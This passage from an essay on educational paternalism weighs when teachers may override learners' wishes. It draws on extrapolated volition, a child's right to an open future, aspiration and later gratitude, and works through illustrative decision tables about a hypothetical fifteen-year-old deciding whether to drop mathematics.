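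White was arguing against his former teacher Richard Peters, who thought that education should centre on subjects in which people seek the truth. Peters reasoned that anyone who seriously asks "why do this rather than that?" is already committed to seeking the truth. White replied that a person can want a true answer to that question without having any reason to take up physics or history. White also sees intrinsic value in ice skating and gardening. His reply is a useful warning for academic teachers, who may easily believe that any rational pupil would want to become more like them.

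White has since moved away from the account of well-being based on informed desires. In *Wellbeing and Education*, he writes that this account has problems, as does its main rival. He now thinks people do well when they are wholeheartedly and successfully absorbed in activities and relationships that are valuable in themselves. What counts as valuable depends on the informed judgements of people with wide experience, not purely on the person's own preferences.

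This change matters for the borrowed rule. Suppose a boy knows all about books, sport and friendship, has thought carefully about them, and still wants to spend his life watching advertisements. On White's earlier view, a teacher would have no reason to object. On his later view, experienced people could say that the boy is missing something, even if he would never agree. The later view is more sensible about the boy, but it gives teachers more room to replace his ideals with their own.

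White doesn't think teachers should set the aims of education, since they have no better claim to do so than other citizens. He wants an independent commission to set the aims after consulting widely, and teachers to choose how to pursue them, because teachers know their pupils. Some aims would concern other people as well as the pupil. For example, pupils would learn how democratic institutions work and practise the values behind them, whether or not they felt any need to.

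*An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing* (2026) makes a broader objection to treating education as a matter of individual wants. It describes education as a communal process in which people grow into the knowledge and values of their groups, and notes that personalising lessons can conflict with keeping a class together so that pupils can collaborate. A girl might prefer, even on reflection, never to work in a group again, but her classmates still need someone to discuss experiments with. Her teacher can use the borrowed rule to work out what would serve her, but also has to consider the rest of the class.

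### Keeping a child's future open

Parents making Dworkin's wager have to predict what their child will welcome, but another approach avoids most of that prediction. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Adults have rights that a small child can't use yet, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Feinberg thought that adults hold these rights in trust for the child, and violate them by closing off important options before the child is old enough to choose.

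In *How Should Children Be Heard?*, Harry Brighouse explains why it helps to focus on the ability to choose. What will be good for a child in adulthood depends partly on what she comes to value, which nobody knows yet. But whatever she comes to value, she will need to be able to judge for herself and act on her judgements.

He uses religion as an example. A young child who had an adult's right to religious freedom wouldn't gain much from it, because her parents control most of what she hears about religion. The right would in practice give them more power over her beliefs. She needs help to develop the understanding and emotional maturity to judge religious claims later. Similarly, if a school let seven-year-olds choose all their own lessons, they might mostly follow their friends' choices.

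Brighouse adds that childhood matters for its own sake. He imagines a world in which drearier childhoods lead to better adult lives. Even there, he says, the best parents wouldn't obviously be those who made childhood dreariest. So a teacher can't justify ten years of boredom merely by pointing to the careers it keeps open.

Nobody can keep every option open, either. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day can't spend those hours on gymnastics, and trying everything for a week won't teach a child to play anything well. In 1973 White wanted pupils to learn about the whole range of possible ways of life. He now thinks that was too much, and that pupils need only enough options to lead a flourishing life. That seems a better standard for a timetable, though someone still has to decide how many options are enough.

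### Learning to value something new

Keeping options open doesn't help a pupil see why any of them is worth taking up. Douglas Yacek (2022), in *Revisiting The Transformative Classroom*, defends teaching that tries to awaken pupils' aspirations. He builds on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people set out to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. In Yacek's version, the learner:

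1. gets a first glimpse of the value of something;
2. recognises how far they are from living by that value;
3. accepts that they would have to change to embrace it;
4. resolves to do so.

Yacek's physics teacher used to tease the class for texting so much and paying so little attention to how the world worked. The teasing got the students to compare themselves with the people physics could help them become. A biology teacher might take a class into a forest several times before any of the students know what the trips mean to them.

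Yacek distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious student already knows that she wants money, a good job or status, and a teacher can tell her how to get them. An aspiring student can't say exactly what she is after, so information isn't enough. She has to experience some of it first, as in Paul's examples of parenthood and durian.

This brings back the clause about being "more the people we wished we were", which the borrowed rule left out, and makes the teacher's role more delicate. *Transformative Education* (Yacek, 2021) describes the hope that education will turn us into the people "we — or at least our educators — know we can be". The teacher is helping the learner towards an aim of her own if the learner already has some idea of that person, but if only the educator does, the aim is so far just the teacher's.

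Several critics have raised similar points about Yacek's work. Mark Schroeder-Strong observes that whether aspiration brings students closer to other people depends on what they aspire to. Yacek considers a student who wants to put down his classmates and prove himself the coolest and funniest of them. He says this isn't aspiration, because aspiration is always directed at something valuable. That settles what the word means, but someone still has to judge what is valuable before encouraging a student's wish to change, and in a classroom that is usually the teacher.

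Bill Merrifield, who has taught in the Arab world, warns that teachers can mistake their own cultural prejudices for the proper result of a transformation. Yacek largely accepts this and says teachers have to know their students and the place where they teach. For example, a country child fascinated by biology might use what she learns to appreciate her work on the family farm more deeply, and doesn't have to leave for university.

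Johan Dahlbeck doubts that teachers can plan such changes. One of his own teachers gave him an old novel, with an inscription calling it a book that has everything. He didn't read it for years, and it never influenced him much, but the gesture did. Yacek replies that only some of these changes happen by accident. Yacek's physics teacher meant to change how the class saw the world, and succeeded.

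These ideas can lead to different ways of teaching. A teacher who relied on future-oriented consent could make a reluctant child practise the piano if the child would probably be glad of it later. The right to an open future wouldn't justify this, since people can live good lives without the piano. A teacher who hoped to awaken an aspiration might play something wonderful and see which children were interested enough to stay afterwards.

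| Idea | Whose judgement counts? | When? | What may a teacher do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-oriented consent | The child's, looking back | Often years later | Impose what the child will probably come to welcome |
| Informed desires | The learner's | Once they know enough of the options | Make pupils try things they wouldn't have picked |
| Open future | The future adult's | When they are old enough to choose | Require the basics and stop important options closing early |
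| Aspiration | The learner's, with guidance from someone who already knows the value | Throughout the learning | Show what is valuable and invite the learner to pursue it |
| The borrowed rule | The learner's, after imagined reflection | Now, as a prediction | Teach towards the predicted want and check it with the learner |

### Infants, six-year-olds and adults

The borrowed rule works badly for very young children because, as Yudkowsky noticed, a baby's extrapolated wants might never lead to an adult human life. He has the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose extrapolated wants might not include being rescued, at least in the sense most other people would mean.

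*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act in, describes a related problem in which an AI tries to help a toddler while working out what the toddler wants. The toddler may seem to the AI too irrational to count as pursuing any goals, which would leave the AI very little to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky suggests that humankind might choose to deal with this by requiring minds to reach a certain level of maturity first, so that a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. He also imagines that the civilisation of the thirty-second century might let infants go their own way and ask who we are to judge them. But he says that sending infants on a course away from humanity seems to him like "following philosophy off a cliff".

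This means a young child's extrapolated volition can't settle what a teacher should teach. A reception teacher has to rely mostly on what nearly every child needs, such as language, friends, safety and some practice at making choices. The child's own likes and dislikes still matter a great deal to how the teacher teaches. As the child gets older and her wants become more settled, the teacher can base more of the teaching on them.

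Yudkowsky expected something similar for humankind under CEV. Once people knew enough and were wise enough for their decisions to match what they would want on reflection, they could simply vote. A teacher can also hand over decisions gradually, perhaps starting with which book to read and ending with whether to stay in education. Brighouse recommends letting children practise making decisions while limiting the risks, since they can't learn to choose well any other way.

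Brighouse also separates what adult learners should decide from what their teachers may decide. He calls a person's view "authoritative" if others must accept it as defining that person's interests, and "consultative" if they must listen to it but needn't act on it. He treats an adult student's wish to learn philosophy as authoritative, but the student's ideas about how to learn it as consultative at best. If a beginner wants to start with Richard Rorty, Brighouse will steer them towards Quine, Putnam and Kripke first. He thinks a child's views are only consultative, even when they concern the child's fundamental interests.

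So with an adult, a teacher should mostly use the borrowed rule to choose how to help the student reach their goal, not to choose the goal itself. If the student still wants a different goal after hearing the teacher's reasons, the teacher should accept that choice, as in Yudkowsky's limit for human helpers.

Learners don't pass from one group to the other at a fixed age. Mark Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, points out that teenagers are often "in search of themselves", but so are many people in their twenties and many people having mid-life crises. If being unsure who you are entitled others to overrule you, they could overrule a lot of adults. He argues that paternalism is wrong when someone acts like your parent but isn't, and that a committed relationship makes it acceptable if it looks to the future and one person helps to form the other. A swimming coach who has earned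 a girl's trust over several years may therefore have some standing to push her about other parts of her life, and much more than a supply teacher who has just met her.

Schroeder also notices that the same child can choose for herself on one day and not the next. His children could pick their own pyjamas at two, but they still have trouble when they are jealous of the colour the other one is wearing. Similarly, a fourteen-year-old may be capable of deciding about art lessons and yet drop them only because her best friend did. Her teacher should consider how she reached this decision as well as how old she is.

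Brighouse defends fixed ages for legal rights such as voting because a government can't assess everyone individually, and a precocious child only has to wait. A teacher who sees the same pupils every week has less reason to rely on age instead of assessing each one.

### From the rule to the classroom

Suppose Nadia is fifteen, goes to a school where mathematics is optional at her age, and wants to drop it. Her teacher could apply the rule like this:

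1. Ask her what she wants and why. She says that maths is pointless and that she would like to be a nurse. It also turns out that she dreads the lesson because of where she sits.
2. Inform her. Nurses calculate doses, and some nursing courses may require a qualification in maths. The teacher should also tell her what she could do with the free hours.
3. Let her try both options. She could move seats, work on some real dosage problems for a fortnight, and sit in on the class she would take instead.
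4. Predict what she would want after more of the same. The teacher can compare her with earlier students who dropped maths, and should put a rough number on how likely she is to regret it.
5. Prefer short distances. If Nadia would change her mind as soon as she read the entry requirements, the teacher is on firm ground. A prediction that she will love geometry at forty deserves much less weight.
6. Keep options open where the prediction is shaky. She might drop the subject for a term but keep the textbook and a way back.
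7. Revise the prediction when she changes or new facts come in.

Asking and informing the learner first may make the prediction unnecessary. If Nadia reads the requirements and decides to stay, the teacher doesn't have to guess what a wiser Nadia would say.

The teacher could most easily manipulate Nadia when informing her. The condition in *Normative extrapolated volition* against "hacking my brain" applies to the teacher as well. A frightening story about one former pupil who dropped maths and ended up unemployed might well persuade Nadia, but it would be very weak evidence about her own chances.

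The teacher should be careful about announcing the prediction, too. Yudkowsky didn't want people to consult their extrapolated volitions for answers, because he thought they should invent their own philosophies. Telling Nadia "You'd want this if you were older" could also keep her from working out her own view, because it gives her a conclusion she can't check, without any of the thinking behind it.

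His preference for warnings over instructions is also useful. Nadia's teacher is better placed to warn her against giving up nursing by accident than to decide that she should be an engineer.

Revising a learner's reflective preferences is hard because a change of mind can be progress or just the result of a bad week. Lang (2025) calls this the "Anchoring Problem" in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a paper about AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser could keep following whoever the user currently wants to be, or hold them to the values they started with. If Nadia wanted to be a nurse in September and says in March, after failing a test, that she no longer cares, her teacher has the same choice.

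Lang recommends that the adviser reason with the user instead of deciding alone. The adviser should take changes seriously, point out where someone's behaviour doesn't match their stated values, and sometimes ask directly whether they are re-evaluating a goal or giving up under pressure. That is good advice for a teacher, who could ask Nadia whether she would still want to stop if she had passed. Her answer may be unreliable in the week of the test, but the teacher can ask again in April.

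### Should Nadia stay in mathematics?

Suppose Nadia still wants to drop the subject after all this, and her teacher is 70% sure that she would regret it. We can give each mistake an illustrative score for the harm it does. Forcing her to stay when she wouldn't have regretted leaving scores 3, for a year of wasted and unhappy lessons. Letting her go when she does regret it scores 5. A correct decision scores 0.

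| What the teacher does | Nadia would regret dropping it (70%) | Nadia wouldn't regret it (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her stay | 0 | 3 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| Lets her drop it for good | 5 | 0 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Lets her drop it and rejoin next term if she likes | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

If dropping maths is final, forcing Nadia to stay is much better, at 0.9 against 3.5. If she can rejoin next term, the loss from a mistaken departure is only 1, and letting her go is slightly better, at 0.7 against 0.9. The teacher is equally sure about Nadia in both cases, so the better option changes only because she can undo her choice more easily in the second.

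On the same figures, if the decision is final, forcing Nadia to stay is worthwhile when the teacher is more than 3 / (3 + 5), or 37.5%, sure that leaving would be a mistake. If Nadia can come back, the teacher needs to be more than 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, sure. A school can therefore make compulsion harder to justify by making it easier to return, provided that returning is a realistic option. If Nadia would be so far behind after a term that the loss from a mistaken departure exceeded about 1.3, forcing her to stay would again be better.

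People usually get more out of a project if they had a say in choosing it. Brighouse thinks this is important, at least for adults and children nearing maturity, but the table leaves it out. Suppose overruling Nadia causes a loss of 1 even when the teacher is right about her, because she works resentfully and gets less practice at deciding. Forcing her would then have an expected loss of 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. That is still better than letting her leave for good, but more than twice as bad as letting her leave with a way back.

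The teacher may also do better to wait before deciding. Suppose the learner could spend five more weeks with a different teacher, after which her present teacher would be either 90% or 30% sure that she would regret dropping the subject. Since the present teacher is 70% sure now, the 90% result must have a probability of two thirds. Assume, as before, a loss of 3 for wrongly making her stay and 5 for wrongly letting her go, and that she cannot return to the subject after dropping it. At 90%, the teacher would make her stay, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. At 30%, the teacher would let her go, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The average is ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.9 for making her stay now. So the trial is worth running if the five weeks themselves add a loss of less than 0.2.

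All of this depends on numbers the teacher made up. Dworkin warns that an argument about what a rational person would accept can be a disguised disagreement about values. A maths teacher may rate the loss from dropping maths at 5 because she can't imagine a good life without it, which would bring her own ideals back into the calculation. She could ask Nadia or a colleague who teaches art to estimate the losses instead.

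Dworkin would also give extra weight to liberty. Writing about laws for adults, he says it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. If a teacher took this to mean that wrongly forcing someone is at least twice as bad as wrongly leaving them free, she would have to be at least 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67%, sure before using force. At 70%, Nadia's teacher would barely meet that threshold, and she would still have to show that nothing gentler would work.

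If Nadia were thirty and taking the course at night school, her teacher could use the calculation to judge how hard to argue for staying, but the decision would be Nadia's.

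## Does later gratitude justify what a teacher imposed?

Suppose Nadia's teacher makes her stay in mathematics, and at thirty Nadia is glad of it. Her retrospective endorsement (a person's later approval of something others did to or for them) seems to show that the teacher won the wager Dworkin described, though the extra years of mathematics helped make her the person who now approves of them. If education shapes the values by which people later judge it, teachers can partly produce the approval that is supposed to justify what they imposed.

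### One child, two grateful adults

Suppose a six-year-old called Mira could have either of two upbringings. In one, her parents and teachers make her practise the cello for three hours a day, and she becomes a cellist. In the other, they make her spend those hours on extra lessons so that she can get into a leading university, and she becomes a lawyer. At thirty, she would rate the two upbringings out of 100 like this:

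| | Mira the cellist | Mira the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Musical upbringing | 90 | 40 |
| Academic upbringing | 40 | 90 |

Mira will tell her parents they were right whether they choose music or extra lessons, so accurately predicting her approval gives them no reason to prefer either upbringing. Averaging the ratings doesn't help, since each upbringing gets (90 + 40) / 2 = 65. In Paul's example, a woman deciding whether to have a child could at least consult the values she already had, but Mira has hardly any views about careers yet.

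The same reasoning could excuse something much worse. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) retells a supposedly true story about an old French clown who explained on television why good young clowns had become rare. When he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. Howard imagines the father reasoning that he was glad his own father had done this to him, so his son would be glad too. The son was glad, as predicted, but that doesn't excuse what the father did.

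John Rawls made a similar point about a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon a philosophical belief and then approve of the treatment. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but she will be glad only because he treated her. Howard thinks Rawls was too quick to dismiss her approval, because all our values have causes. If she can defend her new view with reasons of her own, it doesn't matter so much that a treatment led her to it. Even then, what she says can't justify the treatment unless we also consider what she would have thought without it.

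### The steward and the absent owner

Irvine (2001), in *Doing Right by Children*, compares parents to stewards who look after an estate while its owner is away. Kazez (2013), in *Parenthood's End*, explains that the owner is the adult the child will become, so parents should raise the child as that adult would want, just as a steward tries to run the land as its owner would want. But the landowner already has preferences about the land, whereas the future adult's preferences depend on what the parents do.

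Irvine's solution is for parents to imagine a reasonable adult with fairly typical values and raise the child to satisfy that person. He recommends a "conservative" upbringing, so that at eighteen the child has a good range of choices and the parents haven't already made the important ones. According to Kazez, this would mean in practice that vegans would have to feed their children meat, political activists would leave theirs at home during rallies, and parents who love classical music couldn't demand excellence at it.

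Kazez doubts that a typical upbringing would leave anyone freer. Unusual careers often need early preparation, so a child raised that way can't simply decide at eighteen to become a concert cellist. The child may also have lost the chance to attend the most selective universities. A commenter adds that if everyone raised children with typical values, nobody would challenge those values.

Kazez concludes that parents can't be the servants of the adults their children will become, because parents are forming those adults. But Kazez grants that all adults want a few things, such as health, love and self-respect. That is reason enough to condemn the clown's father, since a child will need healthy legs whatever he comes to value, but it doesn't settle whether to choose the cello or the extra lessons.

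### Being glad it happened

Someone can have good reason to be grateful for a decision and still be wrong to conclude that it was a good one. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes a student who predicts that if she studies tonight, she will be glad tomorrow. This is a good reason to study, because she cares about the exam on both days. Harman also imagines a fourteen-year-old who predicts that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it. Her prediction is probably right, but it's a bad reason to have a baby. Her gladness would come from love for a particular child, and that child doesn't exist yet. Years later, she could truthfully say that she shouldn't have become a mother so young and that she wouldn't change it.

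People also become attached to who they are. Harman thinks a deaf adult can reasonably be glad to have grown up deaf, but that this doesn't show it would be wrong to cure deafness in a baby. Howard doesn't share Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf, but agrees that the adult's gladness doesn't show a cure would be wrong. Parents who chose a cochlear implant could equally predict that they would be glad they had.

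We can accept Harman's argument and still take account of what people say about their own lives, but we should ask them why they are glad. If Mira the cellist says only that she can't imagine being anyone else, her answer is little evidence that her parents chose well. It is better evidence if she can describe what she gained and lost through the training, and what she might have enjoyed about the other life. Teachers who collect grateful letters from former pupils could ask those pupils the same questions.

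Someone who is happy with an outcome may not approve of the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a parent who bets a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can enjoy the money and still think the bet was indefensible. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) describes a prankster who throws your bag into a river when, unknown to you both, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag.

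Chwang thinks consent after the event can sometimes justify an action, but by consent he means that the person doesn't mind the action and gives up any claim to compensation. He considers the worry that adults remember childhood as happier than it was, or dismiss its pains as unimportant. He replies that people can be just as unrealistic about the future when they consent in advance. That is fair, but Mira's approval deserves less weight if she has forgotten how often she cried over the cello.

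A lack of gratitude doesn't prove the teacher wrong either. In the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a passer-by stops someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, and that person then condemns the interference. The passer-by shouldn't interfere again, but was right to do so the first time, provided they had no way of knowing that the person would object. Similarly, a teacher who makes a child learn to read hasn't necessarily wronged him if he grows up to resent it.

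### What the grown child might reject

The philosopher Matthew Clayton is more concerned with what adults might reject about their upbringing than with what they might approve of. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, argues against "enrolling" children in controversial ways of life. Parents enrol a child in a religion when they baptise her, encourage her to pray as believers do, or shape her beliefs with the aim of making her a believer. His argument has three premises:

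1. It is morally troubling if an adult, on reflection, rejects what her parents enrolled her in, so parents have strong reasons to avoid this.
2. People who can think freely about religion and the good life come to different conclusions, so parents know that their child may reject theirs.
3. Parents have adequate ways to raise a child without enrolling her in anything.

He concludes that parents have a weighty reason not to enrol their children. This applies to committed atheists too, and to controversial views about sexuality, careers and which personal goals are worthwhile. By this standard, Mira's parents could introduce her to the cello and support her if she took to it, but not steer her towards it on the grounds that a life of music is best.

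Clayton takes the idea from political philosophy. People don't choose the state they are born into, and it can force them to do things, so some philosophers think its laws should rest on reasons that citizens of different faiths can accept. He points out that children don't choose their families either. Many liberals would let parents raise a child in their religion as long as she can leave it later. Clayton thinks this isn't enough, because she will still have spent her childhood serving ends that other people set for her.

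Clayton makes an exception for justice. Parents should teach a child to treat others fairly even if she might later prefer not to, because her claim to choose her own ends depends on respecting other people's. He also suggests that schools may teach evolution as fact, since citizens need reliable science to make decisions about health and energy. His latest book keeps the central claim that young children are entitled to an upbringing based on reasons they can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they come to hold, according to the abstract printed in Progressive Geographies' *Matthew Clayton, Independence for Children* (2025).

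Clayton avoids the circularity, because parents who follow his advice aren't counting on approval they will produce themselves. But his argument requires an upbringing that no reasonable adult would reject, and *What Parents May Teach their Children* (Franklin-Hall, 2019) argues that there isn't one. Children pick up values even when nobody teaches them. Franklin-Hall has seen preschoolers in Manhattan take an interest in whose apartment is bigger, because visiting adults talk about it. Parents who don't teach religion can often foresee what their child will absorb instead, and if she becomes devout as an adult, she might object that nobody taught her to pray.

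Clayton could answer that these parents didn't intend to give her any particular values. Franklin-Hall doubts that intention matters so much when someone is responsible for a dependent child. Deliberately keeping a child from an education isn't obviously worse than giving her one you know won't work. He also argues that even lessons in fairness need some account of why fairness matters. A six-year-old who asks why she should share won't be helped much by hearing that reasonable people agree she should but disagree about why.

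Franklin-Hall seems right that a child could later reject any upbringing, so the mere possibility of rejection can't rule one out. His conclusion that parents may raise children by their own deepest beliefs is harder to extend to teachers. A teacher has pupils from many families, few of which chose her, and she can leave most religious questions to those families because the children will still have some guidance.

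### Asking people from other upbringings

Teachers at a boarding school might be kind and teach reading and arithmetic well, but also tell their pupils that outsiders lie, that doubt is an illness, and that everyone who leaves is miserable. Most people would call this indoctrination even if nearly all the former pupils were grateful, but they would need to explain why that gratitude doesn't justify it.

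Howard proposes considering how the person would feel in every relevant possible future, not only the one the decision would bring about. By this test, the clown's gratitude doesn't justify his father's decision to break his legs, because if his father had left them alone, he would probably have grown up to be horrified by the idea. The test allows either of Mira's upbringings, as long as the cellist and the lawyer would each consider the other's upbringing acceptable, if not ideal.

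The boarding school is harder. Suppose we ask for ratings from its former pupils as well:

| Upbringing | The cellist | The lawyer | A former pupil of the school | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical | 90 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Academic | 40 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Boarding school | 5 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

If an upbringing needs a rating of at least 30 from everyone, all three fail, because the former pupil thinks the other two put children at the mercy of liars. If it needs 30 from a majority, only the school fails. But a harmless religious minority's upbringing could also fail the majority test just because most people find its customs strange. And if every upbringing in a society taught that girls shouldn't study, people from all of them might approve of keeping girls at home. The result therefore depends on who gives the ratings, and some people's ratings may deserve less weight because of how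 they came to hold their values.

### Learning where one's values came from

Chwang distinguishes ordinary upbringing from brainwashing by asking whether a person came to approve through their own reasoning or through a process that bypassed it. He leaves open exactly where the line falls. One way to apply this test is to tell adults how they acquired their values and see whether they still approve.

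This test excludes approval that depends on people not knowing what was done to them. If Mira learned that her parents chose the cello only because a neighbour was selling one cheaply, she would probably laugh and go on playing. If a former pupil of the boarding school learned that his teachers had invented their stories about outsiders, he might well feel cheated.

However, the clown easily passes this test, since he knows exactly what his father did and why. The school could also prepare its pupils by warning them that outsiders would one day accuse their teachers of lying, so that they would mistake the truth for a lie when someone told them. Approval is more likely to survive when the indoctrination is more thorough, so the test is weakest in the cases where people most need it.

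### Reasons instead of pressure

Another possibility is to judge how adults teach instead of what the grown child says. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, agrees with Clayton that children's independence matters, but thinks parents can respect it while openly arguing for their own values. Parents may try to influence what a child believes, but not to control it. Hohl gives five conditions:

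- They encourage the child to ask questions and reflect.
- They tell the truth, including about views they reject.
- They don't punish the child for disagreeing.
- They don't make the child display loyalty to their values.
- They treat other values with respect.

Hohl also requires parents to make sure that people they don't control have a significant influence on the child, because parents have so much power that even honest persuasion could overwhelm a young child.

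The boarding school clearly fails. So do some more familiar practices, such as saying grace with a toddler every evening until he has become a Christian without realizing it, or sending him to a religious school so that he will adopt its faith. Hohl doesn't object to a vegan parent explaining why she doesn't eat meat and saying that she hopes her child will agree, or to celebrating Christmas, since people can enjoy a festival without adopting the religion behind it.

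Hohl responds to the possible objection that family life isn't a philosophy seminar by noting that children begin asking "why?" at two or three and may ask about the nature of God at four or five. Hohl thinks parents don't need to give them formal arguments but shouldn't pretend to know everything.

This is the best of the tests for detecting indoctrination. People can apply it while the child is still at school, and the school can't pass by indoctrinating its pupils more thoroughly. But it covers only persuasion about contested values, and much of what teachers impose is practice. A cello teacher could make Mira play scales for three hours a day while letting her say that scales are pointless. The five conditions give the teacher no way to judge when three hours is too much. They don't cover the clown's broken legs either, so Hohl needs a separate rule against teaching views that harm children.

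### Keeping a way out

A school can also leave pupils free to reject what it taught them. Requiring this would rule out a school that withholds the qualifications they need elsewhere, or that makes their families cut them off if they leave. It would allow almost any upbringing that a person can realistically leave, including both of Mira's.

Being free to leave may make little difference to indoctrinated pupils, though. Someone who believes that doubt is an illness will try to cure their doubts rather than leave. Franklin-Hall reports Clayton's related worry that giving up a childhood faith can feel like betraying one's parents. Pupils who do leave also can't get back the time they spent. If Mira quits the cello at eighteen, she still can't go back to age six and spend those years on something else.

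The possibility of leaving is therefore most useful when the teacher's methods are also limited. Mira's gratitude at thirty is some evidence that her teachers chose well if they were honest with her, let her complain, and kept other careers open to her, but it doesn't justify lying to her or trapping her.

### A childhood is also part of a life

Judging an upbringing by what the adult thinks of it can neglect how the child felt. Mira the cellist practiced three hours a day from age six to eighteen, or about 13,000 hours. She may consider them well spent, but she judges them as an adult who no longer has to sit through them.

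Clayton discusses the opposite problem, that an adult might reject things that made her happy as a child. The philosopher Colin Macleod calls such things, including carefree play, the intrinsic goods of childhood. Clayton imagines parents who let their daughter dance even though she may later become a puritan and think dancing ungodly. He says they don't wrong her, because they aren't trying to fit her life to a doctrine. Young children also choose to play without much guidance, so parents often only have to let them.

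This is a good defence of dancing, but it doesn't address the case of an adult who approves of a miserable childhood. The best reply builds on Brighouse's point that childhood matters for its own sake, so later gratitude can't make up for a child's unhappiness. The cellist can tell us whether the training was good for her as an adult, but whether it left her enough of a childhood also depends on what she enjoyed and disliked at eight, some of which her teachers could see at the time.

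### Learners who won't give the expected verdict

Most defences of later endorsement assume that the child will grow into an adult who can reason about and judge their education. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, object that philosophers build this "able-mindedness" into their theories by treating typical adult reasoning and speech as the goal. Paternalism is supposed to end when a child reaches that standard, as most children do, but people with intellectual disabilities may never reach it, so others can keep overruling them for life.

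McDonough describes his son Owen, who was twenty-five when the paper appeared and has a diagnosis of autism with moderate to severe intellectual disability. Owen types careful messages to his friends and capitalises every word. His parents tried for years to correct this. Then his uncle suggested that the capitals might help him keep track of the words. Owen does seem to read his own messages aloud more easily than other people's, though he may just like how the capitals look. If his parents had succeeded, they might have taken away something useful while believing they were helping him.

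McDonough and Taylor argue that the usual accounts of rational choice depend on sophisticated language and abstract thought. This is their answer to the possible defence that the ideal of rational choice doesn't require ordinary capitalisation, so Owen's habit could count as a perfectly good choice. They are more sympathetic to Sigal Ben-Porath, who would give children a structured set of options suited to how they actually make decisions. But they warn that teachers may still misread those decisions if their idea of a good decision is narrow.

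The best reply is that learners can show they endorse a lesson by what they do, without having to explain it. Owen went on using capitals through years of correction, which is good evidence of what he prefers. This won't help with learners whose preferences nobody can interpret, so their teachers have to rely more on whether a lesson makes the learners' lives better now.

### Why wait for the adult's opinion?

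Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes coercing children, gives much more authority to what a child wants now. Starr (1994), in *Whose values matter?*, argues that people may use force only to defend themselves or someone else, and that they should defend another person according to that person's own values. If a parent sees something as a threat and the child sees it as a good, Starr's presumption favours the child. On this view, Mira's future gratitude can't justify making her practise today. The movement is still active, and Lucidon (2025), in *Book review of The Sovereign Child by Aaron Stupple with Logan Chipkin*, welcomes a new book about its ideas but complains that Stupple violates his children's privacy by telling stories about them.

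Taking Children Seriously also publishes objections on its website. In a reply included in *Children's legal status*, the writer cites the children at Jonestown who lined up for poisoned lemonade, most of them presumably unaware of the poison, and argues more broadly that infants can't foresee later consequences as adults can. Starr could answer that the children wanted lemonade, not death, so stopping them would have served their own values. The same reasoning applies in Fred's case, where the helper corrects a mistake about what is in the box.

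Teaching a child to read is harder to defend if he sees no point in it, because he may not yet have any value that reading would serve. The best reply to Starr is that a child's present values also come partly from adults. A six-year-old may have learned to hate reading from an impatient teacher, just as the cellist learned to love music from a patient one. Other people helped shape both the child's view and the one he holds as an adult, so neither gets automatic authority from its origin.

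Starr's presumption still rightly puts the burden of proof on the teacher. Mira's teacher can hear her objection today, whereas the cellist's gratitude is only a prediction. To overrule a steady objection, a teacher needs a reason that doesn't depend on which adult the child becomes. Three hours of cello a day doesn't meet this standard, but reading does for most children, because the cellist, the lawyer and nearly anyone else Mira might become would need it.

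## Can teachers and AI tutors tell what learners would endorse?

Mira's cello teacher can see whether she enjoys a lesson and test whether she plays better than last month, but can only guess what she will think of the lessons at thirty. Researchers who study teaching have the same problem. They can measure what learners like now, what they learn, and what they later approve of, but these measures can differ. Someone might learn a lot from a harsh tutor and still think at thirty that it wasn't worth the misery.

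Researchers mostly measure whether learners like a lesson and what they learn from it, because they can do both before the end of term. Neither measure is the same as a reflective preference. A learner can like a lesson because she misjudges what it does for her, and an exam can show that she learned something but not that she would want to know it. Her later approval is closer to a reflective preference if she knows what the alternatives were like, although the teaching may have helped produce that approval.

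### Learning more while feeling it less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared lectures with active classes in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students into two groups. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, and the other had a lecture on equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. All 149 participants therefore experienced both methods.

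The handouts and worked solutions were identical. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried each problem in small groups and saw the solution afterwards.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. Compared with lectures, active classes raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations but lowered the feeling of having learned by 0.56. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical student in an active class outscored about 68% of the lecture students on the test, but rated their own learning lower than about 71% of them did. Students were also keener to have all their physics classes taught as lectures than as active classes.

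Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and all but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think that the students' struggle was a sign of learning, but that students took it as a sign of the opposite. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately.

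If these students wanted to learn physics, they were in Fred's position. They asked for the lecture because they mistakenly thought they would learn more from it. We can't tell from the experiment how many of them would have preferred a pleasant 90 minutes anyway. The tests also came straight after class, so we don't know how much of the advantage lasted until the final exam.

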